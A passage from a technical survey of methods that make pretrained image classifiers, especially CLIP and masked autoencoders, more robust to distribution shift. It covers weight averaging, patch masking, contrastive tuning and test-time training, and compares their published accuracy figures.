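Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5, an equal average of the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights, when nothing is known about the shift. Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a network no better than a random one, but it works here because accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of weights.

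On ImageNet's shifted sets, WiSE-FT raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, and clean accuracy rose by 1.6 points. It also beat plain fine-tuning on six other shifts, by 3.5 points on FMoW, 6.2 on iWildCam and 1.7 to 23.2 on the rest. Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.3 points. The researchers tested it on CLIP, two similar image-text models and a ViT-H pretrained on the labelled JFT images, but not on any network pretrained by reconstruction.

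CLIP loses some of its robustness even when only the classifier head is trained. Wortsman and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on their main network, a large CLIP model, which raised clean accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4% but lowered average accuracy on five shifted sets from 73.3% to 71.8%. When they fine-tuned the whole network, small changes in the training settings changed its robustness a good deal, and the best settings could not be identified from clean accuracy. Larger training steps tended to raise clean accuracy and lower shifted accuracy.

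An MAE has no zero-shot classifier to average with because its pretraining uses no class names or captions. A head fitted to the fine-tuned encoder will not suit the original encoder. Singh and colleagues had the same problem with MSN, which also learns without labels, so they averaged a linear probe with the classifier that LP-FT produces from it. The table gives their results for a ViT-B trained with all the labels, as changes in accuracy under distribution shift relative to ordinary training of the same backbone.

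| Dataset | LP-FT | Average of linear probe and LP-FT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (five shifted sets) | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| iWildCam | −0.2 | −5.9 |
| Camelyon17 | +7.5 | +12.7 |

Averaging helped on tissue slides (Camelyon17), hurt on camera traps and made almost no difference on ImageNet. The ImageNet result looks better when measured by effective robustness, which was +6.7 points for the averaged network, but only because the network lost clean accuracy. The gain on Camelyon17 is less certain than its size suggests, because results there vary widely between runs.

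It is unclear whether averaging would work for an MAE. Its linear probe is a weak classifier, but a weak starting point doesn't rule out a gain. Zero-shot CLIP reached only 16.8% on iWildCam's new cameras, yet averaging it with its fine-tuned version gave 10.9 points more than LP-FT did. On Camelyon17, where zero-shot CLIP was at chance, averaging reduced accuracy under shift from 94.3% for the fine-tuned network to 70.6% for the equal mixture. Singh and colleagues chose α by clean accuracy, which led to α = 1 there, so their "WiSE-FT" result for CLIP on Camelyon17 is plain fine-tuning.

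### Masking and refilling patches during fine-tuning

An engineer can also constrain the network during training. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a labelled dataset in which every red admiral butterfly sits on a flower. A network trained on it may learn to recognise the flower. The paper's method adds the following steps to fine-tuning.

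1. A program scores how much each patch contributes to the network's answer and removes the patches above a threshold, which mostly cover the object.
2. It fills the gaps with patches from the same positions in another training image.
3. It runs the altered image through the encoder in training and through a frozen copy of the pretrained encoder.
4. The loss is the usual classification loss on the original image plus 30 times the squared difference between the two encoders' features for the altered image.

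Once the butterfly is removed, the pretrained encoder's features should no longer indicate a butterfly. If the encoder being trained has learned to associate the flower with the butterfly label, its features will still indicate one, and the added term penalises the difference between the two sets of features.

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. These results are for a ViT-B with 32-pixel patches, and most are averages over three runs.

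| Labelled training | Clean | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 63.4 | 48.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 75.9 | 44.2 |
| WiSE-FT | 76.6 | 52.4 |
| Feature penalty, unaltered images | 76.9 | 51.3 |
| Feature penalty, random patches removed | 77.5 | 51.2 |
| Feature penalty, random patches replaced | 77.6 | 52.7 |
| Feature penalty, object patches replaced | 77.5 | 53.1 |

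The full method gains 8.9 points over plain fine-tuning, and the feature penalty without masking gains 7.1. Keeping the features close to their pretrained values therefore restores most of CLIP's lost robustness. Replacing patches adds up to 1.8 points, with little difference between replacing the object's patches and replacing random ones. Removing random patches without replacing them, as an MAE does, adds nothing.

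Plain fine-tuning is also a weak baseline, because Xiao and colleagues only resized and cropped the images. With 16-pixel patches, it averaged 53.7% on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and their method averaged 64.6%. Hwang and colleagues listed a stronger fine-tuning recipe, apparently for the same CLIP network, that averages 60.0% on these sets. A better recipe alone would have supplied more than half of the gain.

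They tested only CLIP backbones. For an MAE, the penalty would probably prevent the changes the encoder needs to become a good classifier.

### Steering the classifier towards the object

Other methods change which parts of the image influence the answer. RobustViT, which Singh and colleagues tested, fine-tunes a classifier so that the most influential patches match an automatically drawn outline of the object. With MSN and all of ImageNet's labels, it was the only method that improved both effective robustness (by 6.7 points) and shifted accuracy (by 1.1 points). Singh and colleagues did not apply it to Camelyon17, because tissue slides have no central object to outline. Tissue slides are also the kind of image on which the fine-tuned MAE has done best.

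*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) uses parts of the object instead of its outline. A language model lists typical features of each class, such as a long beak for a bird, and a segmentation program finds them in the training images. Fine-tuning then increases the influence of those regions and reduces the influence of the rest of the image. A second loss term rewards confidence in the class the network already predicts, which keeps accuracy from collapsing. The training set was 1,500 images, three for each of 500 ImageNet classes.

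One of the four networks, the convolutional ConvNeXt-V2, probably started from reconstruction pretraining, since its developers designed it together with a form of masked autoencoder. On classes absent from the 1,500 images, its accuracy rose from 22.7% to 31.0% on ImageNet-A and from 42.6% to 49.2% on ObjectNet. The other three networks gained 7.7 to 8.2 points on ImageNet-A and 5.9 to 6.9 on ObjectNet, so the benefit does not seem to depend on the pretraining objective.

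These figures need independent confirmation because the paper's tables are inconsistent. After the same treatment, the ViT-B scores 54.3% on ObjectNet in one table and 42.3% in another. Also, in the main table, four quite different networks score within 0.4 points of each other on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

### Contrastive tuning of a finished masked autoencoder

The method of Lehner and colleagues was designed for MAEs. It adds a short contrastive stage between pretraining and the labelled step:

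1. Pretrain an MAE in the usual way, for 1,600 passes through ImageNet.
2. Replace the decoder with a small network and train only this network for 20 passes with a contrastive loss. The loss pairs each image with the most similar entry in a store of 65,536 recent feature vectors, instead of with an altered copy of itself.
3. Continue with the same loss, now also training the upper half of the encoder and pairing each image with a random one of the k most similar entries in the store. This takes 20 to 80 passes, depending on the network's size and the image alterations.

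The whole procedure uses no labels and adds at most 10% to the computation needed for pretraining. Lehner and colleagues tried it with only crops and flips, and also with BYOL's stronger alterations, which include recolouring and blur. They then fitted linear probes to a ViT-L.

| ViT-L, linear probe | Clean | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 76.0 | 71.7 | 37.0 | 24.3 | 12.3 |
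| Tuned, crops and flips | 80.2 | 76.5 | 42.2 | 28.4 | 21.5 |
| Tuned, BYOL's alterations | 81.5 | 77.9 | 48.8 | 35.8 | 28.2 |

The ImageNet-V2 figures, including the one for the untuned MAE, are about seven points above the line that Recht and colleagues fitted. Lehner and colleagues probably used one of the easier versions of that test set, so these figures are comparable only with each other.

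Both tuned networks beat the MAE on every set. For the version tuned with crops and flips, clean accuracy explains all of the gain on renditions and sketches. With a logit slope of 1, its clean accuracy predicts 42.9% on ImageNet-R and 29.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, slightly more than it scored. The version tuned with BYOL's alterations beats its predictions by 3.8 and 4.9 points, or by 1.4 and 2.0 with the steeper slopes estimated earlier from convolutional networks. So the contrastive loss alone made the MAE's features easier for a linear head to use but not more robust, and any extra robustness came with the recolouring and blur. This supports the view that image alterations account for much of the advantage contrastive networks have over MAEs on degraded images.

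When Lehner and colleagues did not train the small network before updating the encoder, accuracy in a nearest-neighbour test fell from 77.4% to 68.1%. The cause is probably similar to the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues described.

The order of the two objectives matters too. Lehner and colleagues also trained a ViT-L on both losses from the start, using only crops and flips. The contrastive loss immediately dropped by about 30% compared with a version in which it could not influence the encoder. They suspected that the encoder was matching crops by their shared colours. To check, they fitted a linear model to predict an image's colour histogram from the features, and it was more accurate for the jointly trained network. Later contrastive tuning reduced this only partly, as did full fine-tuning with labels and strong alterations. Fine-tuning can therefore leave in place a shortcut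 learned in pretraining.

On renditions and sketches, even the best tuned probe scores well below an ordinary fine-tuned MAE of the same size. The method is more useful when labels are scarce. After fine-tuning on 1% of ImageNet's labels, the tuned ViT-L reached 74.2% clean accuracy, against 67.7% for the plain MAE. Only linear probes were tested under distribution shift, so the method's effect on a fine-tuned classifier's robustness is unknown.

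### Reconstructing each test image before classifying it

All these methods finish training before the classifier is tested. In *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022) instead continue training on the test images. These images have no labels, but an MAE can be trained to reconstruct them without any. Training on a foggy image might adapt the encoder to fog, which could improve classification.

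The team kept the MAE's decoder as well as its encoder, a ViT-L. They trained an unusually large head, a ViT-B, on top of the frozen encoder using ImageNet's labels. For each test image, the program then does the following.

1. It loads the original weights of the encoder, the decoder and the head.
2. It makes 128 copies of the image and hides a different random 75% of the patches in each.
3. The encoder and decoder reconstruct the hidden patches, and one training step adjusts both to lower the squared pixel error. The classification head stays fixed.
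4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has taken 20 training steps.
5. It runs the complete image through the adjusted encoder and the head to get a label.
6. It discards the adjusted weights, so that nothing carries over to the next image.

The baseline is the same encoder and head without steps 2 to 4. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, averaged from the published results for all 15 corruptions.

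| Corruption | Fine-tuned MAE, fixed | Baseline, fixed | Baseline with test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 67.5 | 68.3 | 69.1 |
| Contrast | 7.8 | 6.4 | 9.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 22.0 | 17.4 | 30.5 |
| Glass blur | 15.7 | 18.4 | 36.9 |
| Elastic distortion | 32.4 | 31.6 | 50.7 |
| JPEG compression | 51.2 | 51.2 | 63.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 34.4 | 32.1 | 43.3 |

Test-time training improved accuracy on every corruption, by 11.2 points on average. On ImageNet-A it raised accuracy from 15.3% to 21.3%, and on ImageNet-R from 31.3% to 38.9%. The gains were only 0.2 to 1.2 points on a century of American school portraits, where the task is to label gender and the test set is the most recent quarter of the photographs. With about 5,000 test images, the smaller of these gains could be due to chance.

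These gains are over a weak classifier. The fully fine-tuned ViT-L of He and colleagues scored 57.1% on ImageNet-A and 59.9% on ImageNet-R with no training at test time. Much of its advantage probably comes from the strong image augmentation in its labelled training. Gandelsman and colleagues left out this augmentation because much of it resembles the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so using it would have amounted to training on the test data. That is a fair way to study unforeseen shifts, but ordinary fine-tuning is still the better choice if the goal is the most accurate classifier for drawings.

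Gandelsman and colleagues report that test-time training works poorly on a fully fine-tuned MAE, so an engineer can't simply combine the two methods. Fine-tuning specialises the encoder for recognition, and the reconstruction steps then remove features that the classification head relies on. Test-time training needs an encoder whose features still serve both recognition and reconstruction, so they kept the encoder frozen during training on labels.

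They explain the benefit with a linear model. Its autoencoder keeps one number per image, the component along the direction of greatest variance, u, and the correct answer is proportional to that number. At test time an unknown rotation turns the image, so u is no longer the right direction. The method mixes the training data's table of variances and covariances, Σ, with one computed from the rotated test image x alone,

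M = (1 − α) · Σ + α · x xᵀ,

and uses M's direction of greatest variance instead.

Suppose images have two coordinates with variances 4 and 1, so that u is the first axis, and a test image is (2, 0) with correct answer 2. Rotating it by 60 degrees gives (1, 1.73). The fixed model outputs the first coordinate, 1. With α = 0.5, the new direction lies 37 degrees from the first axis and the output is 1.84. With α = 1, the model would ignore the training data and always output the image's full length, which is correct here but wrong whenever the image also contains irrelevant variation. Gandelsman and colleagues prove that some α above zero always gives a lower average error than the fixed model. The proof does not show how to choose α, and it covers compression to a single number, not masking.

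The choice of reconstruction as the training task also matters. An earlier version of test-time training had the network predict how far an image had been rotated. This lowered accuracy on some objects that look the same from any angle, such as jellyfish, whereas reconstruction mostly helped on them. The training algorithm matters too, because there are no labels to show when to stop. Accuracy fell after too many steps with AdamW, the algorithm used in the MAE's pretraining, but was still rising after 20 steps with plain stochastic gradient descent.

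The method is slow. For each test image, the encoder processes 2,560 masked copies, each with a quarter of the patches, and the weights must also be updated. By a rough count, this takes as much computation as nearly 2,000 ordinary encoder passes, not including the decoder. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge the slowness and did not try to optimise the method. It may suit a few valuable images, such as medical scans, better than a live camera.

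Reconstruction helps here because it lets the classifier learn from an unlabelled image after the shift has happened. The result does not show that reconstruction pretraining produces robust features, since the baseline has the same pretrained encoder and its accuracy on heavily corrupted images is poor. A contrastive network could in principle adapt too, but its objective usually depends on chosen image alterations and comparisons with other images, while an MAE can learn from one image and random masks.

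Gandelsman and colleagues expected the method to suit video better, because a model can also train on earlier frames. *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt* (2026) applies test-time training to long videos. Its network learns to predict the next frame, whereas the earlier approach reconstructs each incoming frame, so the training signal comes from how the scene changes as well as from its appearance. The paper studies video, so it adds no evidence on single photographs under distribution shift.
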